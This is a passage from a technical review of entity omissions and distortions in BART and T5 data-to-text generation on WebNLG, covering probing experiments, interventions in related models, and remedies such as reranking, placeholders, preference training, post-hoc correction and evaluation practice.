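| BART omits or distorts the entity | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| The entity is undetected in BART's text | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| The entity is undetected in T5-small's text | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| The entity is not in the graph at all | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The paper's tables disagree about the balanced accuracy for distortions, so the table above gives both values.

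The logistic regression on twelve features of the input had an F1 of only 0.37 for omissions. The two experiments used different samples, but the gap to 0.69 suggests that the encoder's output contains useful information that those features lack.

The classifier also performed better than the other probe on unfamiliar inputs. Its balanced accuracy for omissions was 0.71 on the training and development inputs, 0.77 on unseen WebNLG inputs and 0.79 on KELM.

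#### The upper bound

The last row of the table comes from a separate classifier that Faille and colleagues trained as an upper bound. It had to tell a graph's entities from ones picked at random from the rest of the data. Its training set had 18,000 graphs and 198,000 entities. The researchers regard an entity that was never in the input as an extreme case of omission, so they did not expect the omission probe to score higher than this classifier.

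An F1 of 0.97 means that the encoder's output usually reveals which entities the input contained. This matters for the claim about lost information, but the paper leaves unclear whether the test included entities that BART later omitted. If it did, the high score suggests that the encoder's output still identifies most of them. Otherwise, running the classifier on omitted entities would be an easy way to check whether the encoder's output identifies them.

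Choosing entities at random also makes the task easier, because a random entity often comes from a different subject area. A classifier could reject an airport in a graph about an astronaut without recognising any names. Replacing San Antonio with San Diego would be a harder test of whether the encoder preserves the exact entity.

#### The controls

A classifier can score well by memorising which names BART tends to get wrong. Faille and colleagues used two controls to test for this.

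In one control, the researchers trained the classifier on random labels. Its F1 fell to 0 and its balanced accuracy to 0.50, from which they conclude that the real classifier had not simply memorised its training data. But random labels also remove any link between a name and its usual outcome. A classifier that relied entirely on such links would fail in the same way, so this control rules out very little.

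In the other, more informative control, the researchers gave BART's encoder random weights and trained the classifier on its output, repeating this with five sets of weights. The mean balanced accuracy for omissions was 0.49, no better than guessing. An untrained encoder still produces different vectors for different names, so telling names apart does not seem to be enough to detect omissions. The classifier trained on the pretrained encoder's output must use something BART learned in training, although that could simply be how common a name is.

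#### Entities with more than one outcome

A stricter test uses entities that BART mentions in some texts and omits in others, so the classifier cannot get the answer from the name alone. About 13% of the entities in the manually labelled data were of this kind. On these, the omission classifier had an F1 of 0.81 and a balanced accuracy of 0.74. For entities that BART sometimes mentioned and sometimes distorted, the distortion classifier had an F1 of 0.84 and a balanced accuracy of 0.81.

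The F1 for omissions is higher than the 0.69 for all entities, but the balanced accuracy is slightly lower. F1 tends to rise when errors make up a larger share of the test cases, so these entities were probably not easier to classify. The balanced accuracy of 0.74 is still well above chance, which is the best evidence that the classifier uses more than the entity's identity.

Memorising entity names could still have helped the classifier. If BART omitted an entity 19 times and mentioned it once, always predicting an omission for that entity would be right 95% of the time. The corpus also contains texts from the same graph with its triples in different orders, and Faille and colleagues do not state that they kept all versions of a graph in the same part of the data. If they did not, the classifier may have been trained on graphs nearly identical to those it was tested on.

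#### Different signals for omissions and distortions

The omission classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.48 when tested on distortions, and the distortion classifier had 0.51 on omissions, which is about what guessing would give.

This result suggests that omissions and distortions have partly different causes. If the encoder represented an entity weakly and the decoder then either dropped or garbled it, a classifier that detects weakly represented entities should find at least some errors of both kinds. A simpler explanation may be that the training data for omissions counted distorted entities as "not omitted", so the classifier learned not to flag them.

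#### The same test on T5

The classifier worked about as well on T5-small, with an F1 of 0.80. The fairest comparison is with its F1 of 0.79 on BART with automatic labels, although one of the paper's tables lists the T5 result next to the 0.69 for manually labelled omissions.

The T5 result therefore extends the finding to a second encoder, but only for undetected entities, and it provides almost no evidence about distortions. On BART, the predictions of classifiers trained on automatic labels correlated with those of classifiers trained on manual labels at 0.70 for omissions but only 0.07 for distortions, probably because the automatic checker accepts many misspelt names.

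### From prediction to cause

The researchers have stated their conclusion with varying strength. The 2024 paper holds the encoder responsible for "some loss of information", and the French summary of Faille's thesis calls it at least partially responsible. Gardent (2023) went further in a lecture abstract, which states that omissions "can be tracked back to the encoder".

The probes alone don't establish any of this. With greedy decoding, the encoder's output completely determines the text, so a powerful enough classifier could predict every omission from that output, even if the decoder caused them all. For example, if a fault in the decoder made it skip every date, a classifier could learn to predict these omissions perfectly because the encoder's output shows which entities are dates.

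Faille and colleagues acknowledge that probing relies on correlations, and they recommend changing the encoder's output and observing the effect on the text. The classifier could be detecting a loss of information, unfamiliar names, or a choice about which facts to express.

#### Unfamiliar names

BART makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs, so any sign of unfamiliarity in the encoder's output would help a classifier. Language models seem to have such signs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's internal vectors that indicate whether it recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing the vectors along these directions affected whether a chat model refused to answer. The directions also disrupted later attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that normally pass on an entity's attributes.

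If BART works similarly, an unfamiliar name could reach the decoder intact and still disrupt how the decoder uses it. However, the models in these experiments had to recall facts from training, whereas BART has the facts in its input.

Older work on translation also suggests that the trouble can begin before the encoder's layers. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, studied sentences for which an English-German model had produced a translation with almost no words in common with the human one. They tested how well a probe could predict the words of the human translation from each layer of the encoder:

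| Vectors used | All sentences | Failed translations |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors, before the first layer | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| After the sixth and last layer | 43.4% | 31.5% |

When the probe used the decoder's cross-attention to match the words of the two languages, most of the gap was already in the input vectors, so the encoder's layers cannot have caused that part. Without cross-attention, the gap grew from 7.3 points before the first layer to about 17.5 after the last, and Yan and colleagues infer that cross-attention makes up for some of the encoder's weaknesses. But the overall score and the score for failed translations both rose substantially between those two points. The score for failed translations was 54% of the overall score before the first layer and 57% after the last, so the encoder did not widen the gap in relative terms.

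How the researchers chose the failed translations may explain part of the gap. A very free human translation shares few words with the model's output, and its words are also hard for a probe to predict.

The same layer-by-layer comparison would be useful for BART. If a classifier could predict omissions as well from the input vectors as from the encoder's final output, the encoder's layers would be an unlikely cause of the omissions.

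Recent results for prompted models do not clearly link unfamiliarity to omissions. In tests by Kochelka and colleagues, the three smallest models added unsupported information to 12.8% of the texts for inputs they had classified as fictional, compared with 3.6% for inputs classified as factual. Omissions were less common for inputs classified as fictional (7.1%) than for those classified as factual (9.7%). This evidence is weak because only one of the three models classified most of its inputs as fictional, so the figures may reflect differences between the models.

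#### A choice about what to express

The encoder may also influence which facts the text includes. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder could learn to mark some facts as central and others as minor. If the decoder then skipped the minor ones, a classifier could predict the omissions from those marks, even though the encoder's output still contained every entity.

Something similar happens in Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder model for speech recognition. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) changed the model's internal vectors and found that its encoder represents information about which words are likely in context, as well as sounds. This kind of experiment is still missing for BART.

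### Experiments that change the model's internals

In an intervention, researchers change one part of a model while it runs and check whether the output changes. The recent interventions described here were on models recognizing speech, translating or answering simple questions, not on models turning triples into text, but they show how errors can arise in related models.

#### Correcting errors from either end

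Glazer and colleagues made 700 artificial recordings in which one word was unexpected, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word for 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the output of one Whisper component at a time with that component's output for white noise, to see whether this restored the word actually spoken.

Changing an encoder component corrected 130 of the 153 errors (85%), and changing a decoder component corrected 126 (82%). Together, the two approaches corrected 136. If that total counts each error once, either change alone could correct 120 of the errors, so neither part was solely responsible for them.

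These rates may be too high, because the researchers tried many components and counted an error as corrected if any of them worked, so some corrections could have happened by chance.

Other errors had a narrower source. On 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself, changing the cross-attention in one decoder layer stopped 76% of the repetitions, and changing it in another layer stopped a further 13%. Changing the decoder's self-attention had no measurable effect. A similar fault could explain why some generated texts repeat a phrase.

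The encoder's output can trigger an error even when the mechanism that produces it is in the decoder. When Glazer and colleagues skipped the last few encoder layers and passed the unfinished vectors to the decoder, about 60% of the outputs contained repetitions.

#### A readable signal may not control the output

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the experiment needed for BART. It covers recordings without speech, such as street noise, which Whisper often transcribes as if someone were talking. As with BART, a simple classifier could predict these errors from Whisper's encoder output better than chance.

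The researchers then changed that output in two ways. The first method added the average difference between the vectors of recordings with and without errors. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a small number of active features, and adjusted the ten features most closely linked to errors. The table compares both with an earlier method, Calm-Whisper, which switches off a few attention heads in the decoder. The first column gives the share of recordings without speech that Whisper's filters accepted as speech, and the second the word error rate on clear speech.

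| Change to Whisper large-v3 | Accepted as speech | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% |
| Average difference added to the last encoder layer | 90.2% | 4.1% |
| Ten features adjusted in the last encoder layer | 30.7% | 2.4% |
| A few decoder heads switched off | 24.1% | 3.6% |

Adding the average difference had little effect, although a classifier could detect the signal in the same kind of vectors. A probe can therefore predict an error without providing a good way to prevent it.

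Adjusting the ten features worked much better, which is causal evidence that the encoder's output matters. But switching off decoder heads worked slightly better still. An error that disappears after a change to the encoder did not necessarily start there, because the change may only compensate for a fault in the decoder.

#### When the model has the name but fails to copy it

Turning a triple into text usually means copying names from the input. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied copying in Qwen3-8B, a decoder-only model. They placed 100 names of famous people in five short prompts and asked the model to repeat the name. In one prompt, they told the model that a famous person, such as Einstein, was the user's friend and then asked for the friend's name.

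The researchers stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name. The position where the model writes its answer could still attend to the name directly. Even so, almost half of the answers referred to the right person by a different name, such as "George" for Orwell or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for Tolkien. The model still had the person's identity but had trouble reproducing the exact name.

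With two of the prompts, the model often gave a wrong name or no name at all. For example, when asked to find the person in a list that included Nobel, it answered "Mouse". In these cases, attention from the answer position to the name had dropped sharply. Restoring that attention to its normal level corrected almost all of the answers, if other names for the right person are counted as correct.

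The two failures resemble distortions, where a model may find an entity but reproduce its name badly, and omissions, where it may not attend to the entity at all. This would fit the finding that a classifier trained on one kind of error cannot detect the other. The comparison is loose, however, because these failures were caused deliberately and famous names are easier to recover from memory than most names in WebNLG.

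The experiment also suggests how an encoder could contribute to an omission without losing the entity. The surrounding words generally did not store the name, but they helped the model find it later. In BART, the encoder's self-attention connects "San Antonio" with "birthPlace" and "John E Blaha". If those connections were weak, the decoder might fail to attend to the city's vectors after writing "born in", even if those vectors were intact.

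Changing attention can also produce omissions in longer texts. In *Translation Heads* (2026), researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in Gemma 3 12B that carry the meaning of a sentence into its translation. The model still wrote French, but it left out information or changed the meaning. When they switched off a different 1%, which control the output language, the model mixed French with other languages. These examples show that a failure of attention can cause omissions in a decoder-only model, but they don't show how often this happens without interference.

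### Why attention weights alone are not enough

Recording BART's cross-attention would be a quick way to check whether its decoder gave omitted entities less weight, but averages of these weights can mislead. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder that translates between 200 languages. Every sentence begins with a language tag, and such tokens can attract a large weight at every step. When researchers average over many steps and sentences, these tokens dominate the result and hide how much attention the rest of the input receives.

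An alternative is to estimate how much each input token contributed to each output token. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) does this with layerwise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the layers of the network. It tests the hypothesis that the contributions stay nearly constant from one step to the next when a translation model hallucinates. For BART, one could check whether the decoder keeps using the same few triples and not the omitted one. Like a probe, this would not show what causes the pattern.

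### An experiment that could separate the two

The 2024 corpus is a good starting point for an intervention because it contains many graphs in several orders. For some graphs, BART probably mentions an entity when given one order and omits it when given another, although both inputs contain the same facts.

Suppose a model omits an entity when the triples are in one order but mentions it when they are in another. Researchers could rerun the first order, replacing the encoder's vectors for that entity with those from the second. If the entity then appears in the text, the encoder's representation of it affected whether it was mentioned. As a control, they should also replace the vectors of an unrelated entity, because any disturbance might change the text.

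They could then restore the original vectors and increase the decoder's cross-attention to the missing entity. If BART now writes the correct name, the encoder had preserved it and the decoder had failed to use it. If BART garbles or still omits the name, a loss in the encoder becomes more likely.

Both changes might work on the same text, as they did for many of Whisper's errors. The omission would then depend on how the encoder and decoder interact, and researchers could try to prevent it in either one.

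## Reducing omissions and distortions

The simplest remedies leave a fine-tuned BART or T5 unchanged and choose more carefully among the texts it can produce. Others change the input, train the model further or correct its output. Few studies have counted omissions in WebNLG texts before and after applying a remedy, so much of the evidence comes from other datasets or from word-overlap scores.

### Reranking

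Beam search normally returns the most probable of its finished texts. Reranking scores each of these texts for faithfulness and returns the one with the best score. It works only if at least one candidate is faithful and the score can identify it.

#### Reconstructing the triples

A reverse model, trained to turn texts back into triples, can score a text by the probability it assigns to the original triples given that text. If the text leaves out John E Blaha's birth date, this probability should be low.

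The Ohio State University team behind OSU, one of the best T5 systems in the 2020 WebNLG shared task, tried this without success. Their paper, *Leveraging Large Pretrained Models for WebNLG 2020* (Li, Maskharashvili and colleagues), reports that BLEU on the English development set fell from 46.5 to about 45.3 with each of three versions of the score. The texts were already almost flawless, so there was little to improve.

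The Russian texts had more room for improvement, but reranking made them worse. It changed 174 of the 1,102 test texts. The original was better in 41 cases and the reranked text in 18, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004, sign test). In the other 115 cases, both texts were acceptable or both failed.

Li and colleagues suspect that their reverse model was too weak. The order of the triples may also have been a problem, because the main version of the score measures how well the text predicts the exact input string, and a faithful text that presents the facts in a different order may score lower. The method is also poorly suited to detecting additions, because a text with an invented fact can still contain everything needed to reconstruct the triples.

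When the researchers instead picked the candidate closest to the human-written text, BLEU rose to 55.1, which they took as a sign that better reranking could help considerably. But BLEU measures similarity in wording and does not show how many of the candidates were faithful.

#### Classifying the errors

A classifier trained on artificial errors gave better results. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) introduced errors into correct texts by deleting the shortest sentence (an omission), inserting a sentence from another text (an addition), or replacing one value with another from the same input (a wrong value). They trained RoBERTa to recognise these errors and used it to rerank five candidates. Texts that the classifier labelled accurate ranked first, and the generator's own scores broke ties.

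Crowdworkers compared the outputs for 150 WebNLG inputs with human-written texts. They judged 80% of the outputs accurate without reranking by the classifier and 84% with it, while the fluency rating hardly changed (5.20 and 5.23 out of 7). The gain is only six texts, but accuracy also rose on the three other datasets, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The generator was GPT-2, a decoder-only model, but the same classifier could rerank texts from BART or T5.

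Accuracy on WebNLG, as measured by the classifier itself, rose much more, from 81.4% to 91.7%. This is not independent evidence, because the system chose texts that the classifier accepted. The figures still help estimate how often reranking has an acceptable alternative to choose. The classifier rejected the first choice for 18.6% of the inputs and accepted an alternative for just over half of these. It accepted none of the five candidates for the remaining 8.3% of inputs, which need another remedy.

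The artificial errors included no misspelt names, so a classifier trained on them may accept distortions like "Lionsburg" unless its training data also include misspellings.

### Tracking mentions through cross-attention

Reranking can also work without a second model. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, used the decoder's cross-attention to infer which parts of the input a text had mentioned. They tested the method, SEA-GUIDE, on three datasets whose inputs consist of slots. A slot is an attribute with a value, such as a video game's rating, and corresponds roughly to the property and object of a triple.

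They found three useful patterns in T5-small and BART-base:

- Just after the decoder has copied a word from the input, its first layer gives that word a very high weight.
- Just before the decoder paraphrases a value, the lower layers give the value a fairly high weight. For example, the weight on "poor" rose before the model wrote "distasteful".
- When the decoder is about to end the text, it often gives weight to a slot that it has not mentioned.

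The algorithm applies these patterns during beam search with ten candidates:

1. At each step, take the highest weight that any attention head gives to each input token. Record a certain mention if the weight in the first layer exceeds 0.9.
2. Average the weights over the lower half of the layers. Record an uncertain mention if the result exceeds 0.4 for T5-small or 0.3 for BART-base.
3. When the end marker becomes the most probable token, average over all layers. If a slot's weight exceeds 0.1, delete any uncertain mention of it, but keep certain mentions.
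4. Choose the finished text with the fewest unmentioned slots. If several are tied, use the normal beam search score.

Juraska and Walker measured the slot error rate, which is the share of slots that a text omits, states wrongly or repeats. A rule-based program counted the errors, and at least 94% of those it reported were real. The last column below shows the error rate when the same program also chooses among the ten candidates, which is roughly the lowest rate that any choice among them could achieve.

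| Dataset and model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | SEA-GUIDE | Choice by the rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games, T5-small | 1.65% | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| Video games, BART-base | 2.70% | 2.02% | 1.1% | 0.39% |
| Restaurants (E2E), T5-small | 1.60% | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Restaurants (E2E), BART-base | 1.97% | 3.39% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Several domains (MultiWOZ), T5-small | 1.15% | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |
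| Several domains (MultiWOZ), BART-base | 1.18% | 1.12% | 0.63% | 0.40% |

SEA-GUIDE removed almost all errors on the restaurant data and a little under half of those left by beam search on the other two datasets. Ordinary beam search produced more errors than greedy decoding on the restaurant data, as it did in the automatic counts for BART on WebNLG. A wider beam without a coverage check can therefore increase omissions.

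BLEU stayed about the same or rose slightly compared with beam search. On a GPU, the method was 11% to 18% slower than beam search with rule-based reranking. Improving coverage can also make the wording less natural. When BART-base tracked only exact copies in the video game data, the error rate fell further, to 0.91%, but BLEU also fell, probably because the method then rejected good paraphrases.

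SEA-GUIDE has trouble with yes/no values. In one example, the input listed a game as available on Linux and the generated text stated the opposite, but SEA-GUIDE detected no error. It also cannot detect additions. It is probably weak on distortions too, because the decoder can attend to the right name while misspelling it. BART-large often distorted names, for example by writing "Transportal Tycoon" for "Transport Tycoon", and SEA-GUIDE reduced its error rate only from 1.78% to 1.41%.

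### What a gain from decoding says about the encoder

These results seem to conflict with Faille and colleagues' findings that different decoding methods often omitted the same entities and that the encoder's output helped to predict omissions. But the methods they compared all choose tokens by probability, without rewarding a text for covering the input, so any of them can miss a complete text that is slightly less probable than an incomplete one.

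If choosing a better candidate from ten corrects an omission, the encoder's output must usually have contained the missing information. This was true of nearly every error on the restaurant data. The third attention pattern also suggests that the decoder could still access the omitted slot when the text ended. These errors occurred mainly because the model gave the incomplete text a higher probability than the complete text.

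Restaurant descriptions are an easy case, though, because they have eight kinds of slot and a small set of values that recur throughout the training data. Much of the evidence about BART's encoder comes from WebNLG and KELM graphs with unfamiliar names. For such a graph, all ten candidates may omit or garble the same entity. The encoder could therefore cause a larger share of the errors when the input is unfamiliar.

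A simple test of whether reranking could correct omissions would be to generate ten texts for each WebNLG test input and check whether any of them correctly mentions the entities missing from the model's first choice. If none does, reranking would not help, and the cause could still be either the encoder or the decoder.

### Ordering or splitting the triples

Another approach is to make the input easier to verbalise. A planning model can put the triples in a sensible order before T5 turns them into text, so that T5 does not also have to organise the content.

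The 2020 shared task provides little evidence that planning reduces omissions. Amazon's system used a planner followed by T5-large, while OSU fine-tuned T5-large without a planner and submitted its texts without reranking. An automatic checker failed to find at least one entity in 185 texts from each system. On unfamiliar categories, Amazon had the higher BLEU score (0.49 against 0.47), but Castro Ferreira and colleagues reported slightly higher human ratings of coverage for OSU (96.0 against 94.1). The planner may have improved the wording without improving coverage. TGen, which also used a planner, did considerably worse than both.

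Splitting a large input into smaller ones is more promising, although the evidence is indirect. In Russian, OSU's model omitted squid from the ingredients of the dish arròs negre when the input had three triples, but included it when the input had two. Li and colleagues checked a sample of the Russian texts that reranking had left unchanged. They judged 46 of 70 correct for inputs of one to three triples, but only 9 of 61 for inputs of four to seven.

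Splitting a six-triple input into two inputs of three could make the output more accurate. If each text had a 66% chance of being correct, both would be correct 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66), compared with 15% for the long inputs in the sample. This estimate assumes that errors in the two texts are independent and that the facts divide neatly into two groups. Joining separately generated texts can also cause repetition and awkward pronouns, which may make the result less fluent.

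### Replacing names with placeholders

Placeholders can prevent distorted names. The system replaces each entity with a marker such as ENTITY-1, the model generates a text with these markers, and a program puts the names back. Because the model never has to spell "Olga Bondareva", it cannot distort the name into "Olgaondarev".

Huawei's 2020 system used a more flexible version of this method. Names often appear in a different form in the training texts, so Zhou and Lampouras (2020), in *WebNLG Challenge 2020*, found them by comparing the meanings of phrases instead of their spelling. After generation, a second model adapted each name or number to its sentence, for example by turning "1986 04 15" into "April 15th 1986". If the adapted form differed too much from the original, the system kept the original.

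They compared this system with one that used ordinary word pieces. The table gives their BLEU scores:

| Part of the test set | Placeholders | Word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Seen categories | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Unseen entities | 42.4 | 10.8 |
| Unseen categories | 29.1 | 7.9 |

Placeholders helped greatly with new names. Zhou and Lampouras also observed that the word-piece system tended to omit values, especially in longer inputs, while the placeholder system was less fluent but avoided omitting values or adding superfluous ones.

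Neither system used a pretrained generator, so BART and T5 have less to gain from placeholders. Without placeholders, FBConvAI's BART system scored 50 BLEU on unseen entities, and OSU's T5 system scored 52. Placeholders may even remove useful information, since a pretrained model may have learned that San Antonio is a city but can't use that information when the name is replaced with ENTITY-2.

Placeholders do not ensure that statements about the named entities are correct. Raters scored Huawei's texts lower for correctness on less familiar input, with 90.3 on seen categories, 84.1 on unseen entities and 73.4 on unseen categories. The system also relied on the model to keep the placeholders in input order. If the model swaps two of them, the program inserts correctly spelt names in the wrong places.

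For BART or T5, it may be safer to use placeholders only for names and numbers that the model often distorts, and to keep a description of each entity's type in the input. Tests of this approach would need to check whole triples, because a count of entities alone would probably improve even if the relations got worse.

### Training on preferred and rejected texts

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model only on texts to imitate. Preference optimisation also uses texts to avoid, which can include outputs that omit a fact, so it can penalise omissions directly.

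Song and Gardent (2025), in *MuCAL*, created such examples without human annotators. They had six large language models each write a text for every one of 18,723 graphs from KELM, which gave seven candidates per graph including the original KELM text. A separate model, MuCAL, scored how well each candidate matched the graph, and they kept the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates as a pair.

They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from a fine-tuned model and minimises the following loss:

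Loss = − log σ(β × [log (P(good | x) / P₀(good | x)) − log (P(bad | x) / P₀(bad | x))])

Here *x* is the graph, P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under the original fine-tuned model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how closely the model in training stays to the original. The loss falls as training makes the good text more probable relative to the bad one.

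The method depends on how well the scorer recognises errors. Song and Gardent trained MuCAL partly on graphs with a swapped subject and object or a wrong property. After this training, MuCAL matched 73.5% of texts to the right graph when the alternatives included damaged versions of that graph. Without it, MuCAL matched 46.4%, and FactSpotter matched 32.7%. Choosing only the best and worst candidates makes the task easier, but some pairs may still reward the wrong text.

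The researchers tested DPO on three small decoder-only models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. On 472 graphs from unfamiliar domains, all three produced texts closer to the references after DPO than after ordinary fine-tuning or with three examples in the prompt. On more familiar data, DPO led to lower BLEU but higher METEOR than ordinary fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to more paraphrasing.

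Longer texts could be another explanation, because METEOR rewards including the reference's words more than it penalizes extra ones. Gardent reports in *Text and Knowledge Graphs Similarity and Generation* that DPO also made the texts more consistent with the input graph. This is encouraging, but the evaluation relied on automatic scores and did not count omissions or additions separately.

DPO needs only the probability of a text given its input, so it should also work with BART and T5. If it worked on unfamiliar graphs, that would be consistent with the idea that ordinary fine-tuning gives models too little incentive to cover the input. The result would not show whether the encoder or the decoder had caused the errors, because training can change both.

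### Correcting the text afterwards

A checker that identifies individual errors can also help correct them. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues gave their XQDT detector the triples and a generated text, and it listed the omitted, incorrect and extra facts. They turned this list into instructions for a language model, which revised the text, and repeated the process up to three times.

In one of their examples, the text about *The Quine Tapes* never connected Universal Music Group to the album. After one round, the revised text stated that Universal was also the album's record label, but it repeated the album's full title and was clumsier.

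The researchers applied the method to WebNLG texts from Control Prefix, which also wrote this example. The table gives BLEU and METEOR after three rounds with two different revision models:

| Source of feedback | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, no revision | 53.81 / 41.58 | 53.81 / 41.58 |
| XQDT | 53.69 / 41.85 | 53.88 / 41.86 |
| FactSpotter | 53.35 / 41.63 | 53.45 / 41.65 |
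| Entailment | 52.48 / 41.22 | 53.08 / 41.60 |
| The revision model itself | 51.54 / 40.82 | 47.26 / 39.72 |

XQDT's feedback barely changed the scores. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues explain that Control Prefix was already strong, which left little room for improvement. Word-overlap scores also change little when a revision adds a single fact, so counting omissions before and after revision would be more informative.

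Asking a model to improve a text without a checker lowered every score in the table. Some of the edits may have been harmless rewording, but the table shows no benefit to justify the risk.

The main danger of correction is that a false alarm from the detector can lead the revision model to damage a correct sentence, whereas during evaluation it would only distort a score. On hand-checked KELM texts, the detector's precision was 69%, so about three in ten of its reports were wrong. A cautious system would revise only texts with reported errors, and would accept a revision only if a different checker found it more faithful than the original.

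The revision model reads the triples again, so it can correct an error whether the encoder or the decoder caused it. A successful correction is therefore little evidence of which one was responsible.

### Falling back on rules

Rule-based systems avoid most omissions by design. RALI groups the triples into sentences and fills about 200 handwritten templates. DANGNT-SGU makes its templates from the training texts by replacing the subjects and objects with placeholders. In the 2020 human evaluation, both systems scored high on coverage, but raters scored their fluency 11 to 12 points below that of the human-written references.

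RALI's fluency rating fell from 79.2 on seen categories to 74.6 on unseen ones, but its coverage rating rose slightly, from 93.8 to 95.8. This reliability requires someone to provide a template for each new property, as FORGe's developers did.

Language models can now do some of this work. In Lango and Dušek's experiments, for example, a program written by GPT-4.1 agents omitted facts far less often than a fine-tuned BART model.

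A practical compromise is to use templates only when the neural model fails. The system generates several candidates with BART or T5 and returns the best one that passes a checker. If none passes, it uses a template. Most inputs then produce fluent text, and the difficult ones produce plain but complete sentences. Where a mistake could do serious harm, such as in medical or financial data, using templates for everything may be worth the loss of fluency.

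### Checking that a remedy worked

A remedy that leads a model to write more can reduce omissions while increasing additions, so it is important to report precision and recall separately.

The combined F1 score can hide this trade-off, as the three triples about John E Blaha show:

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John E Blaha, born in San Antonio, was a fighter pilot. | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
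| John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 1942-08-26, was a fighter pilot in Vietnam. | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The second text adds the missing date but also a claim that the input does not support. Its F1 score is higher than the first text's, although many users would consider the first text safer.

A remedy should be evaluated with a different checker from the one used to select texts, train the model or correct its output. Otherwise, the remedy may only have produced texts whose errors the checker misses. For example, if a reranker accepts misspelt names, its score will not reflect an increase in these distortions.

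People should then compare a sample of the texts from before and after the change, without knowing which is which. To save time, they can skip texts that did not change, as Li's team did with its Russian texts. For each remaining pair, they should record omissions, distortions, incorrect triples and additions, because no automatic checker finds additions reliably.

A sign test on the pairs shows whether an improvement could be due to chance. If six texts lose their omissions and none gains one, the p-value is 0.03; if only five lose them, it is 0.06. A second test should compare how many texts gained and lost an addition, but in a small sample, the lack of a significant increase does not prove that additions stayed the same.

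The sample should include enough unfamiliar entities and properties to report results on them separately. A remedy can look useless on the WebNLG development set because the model makes few errors there, or look effective on familiar data but fail on new names. Errors on large inputs should also be counted separately, because the model has more facts to omit and the remedy has more chances to add something false.
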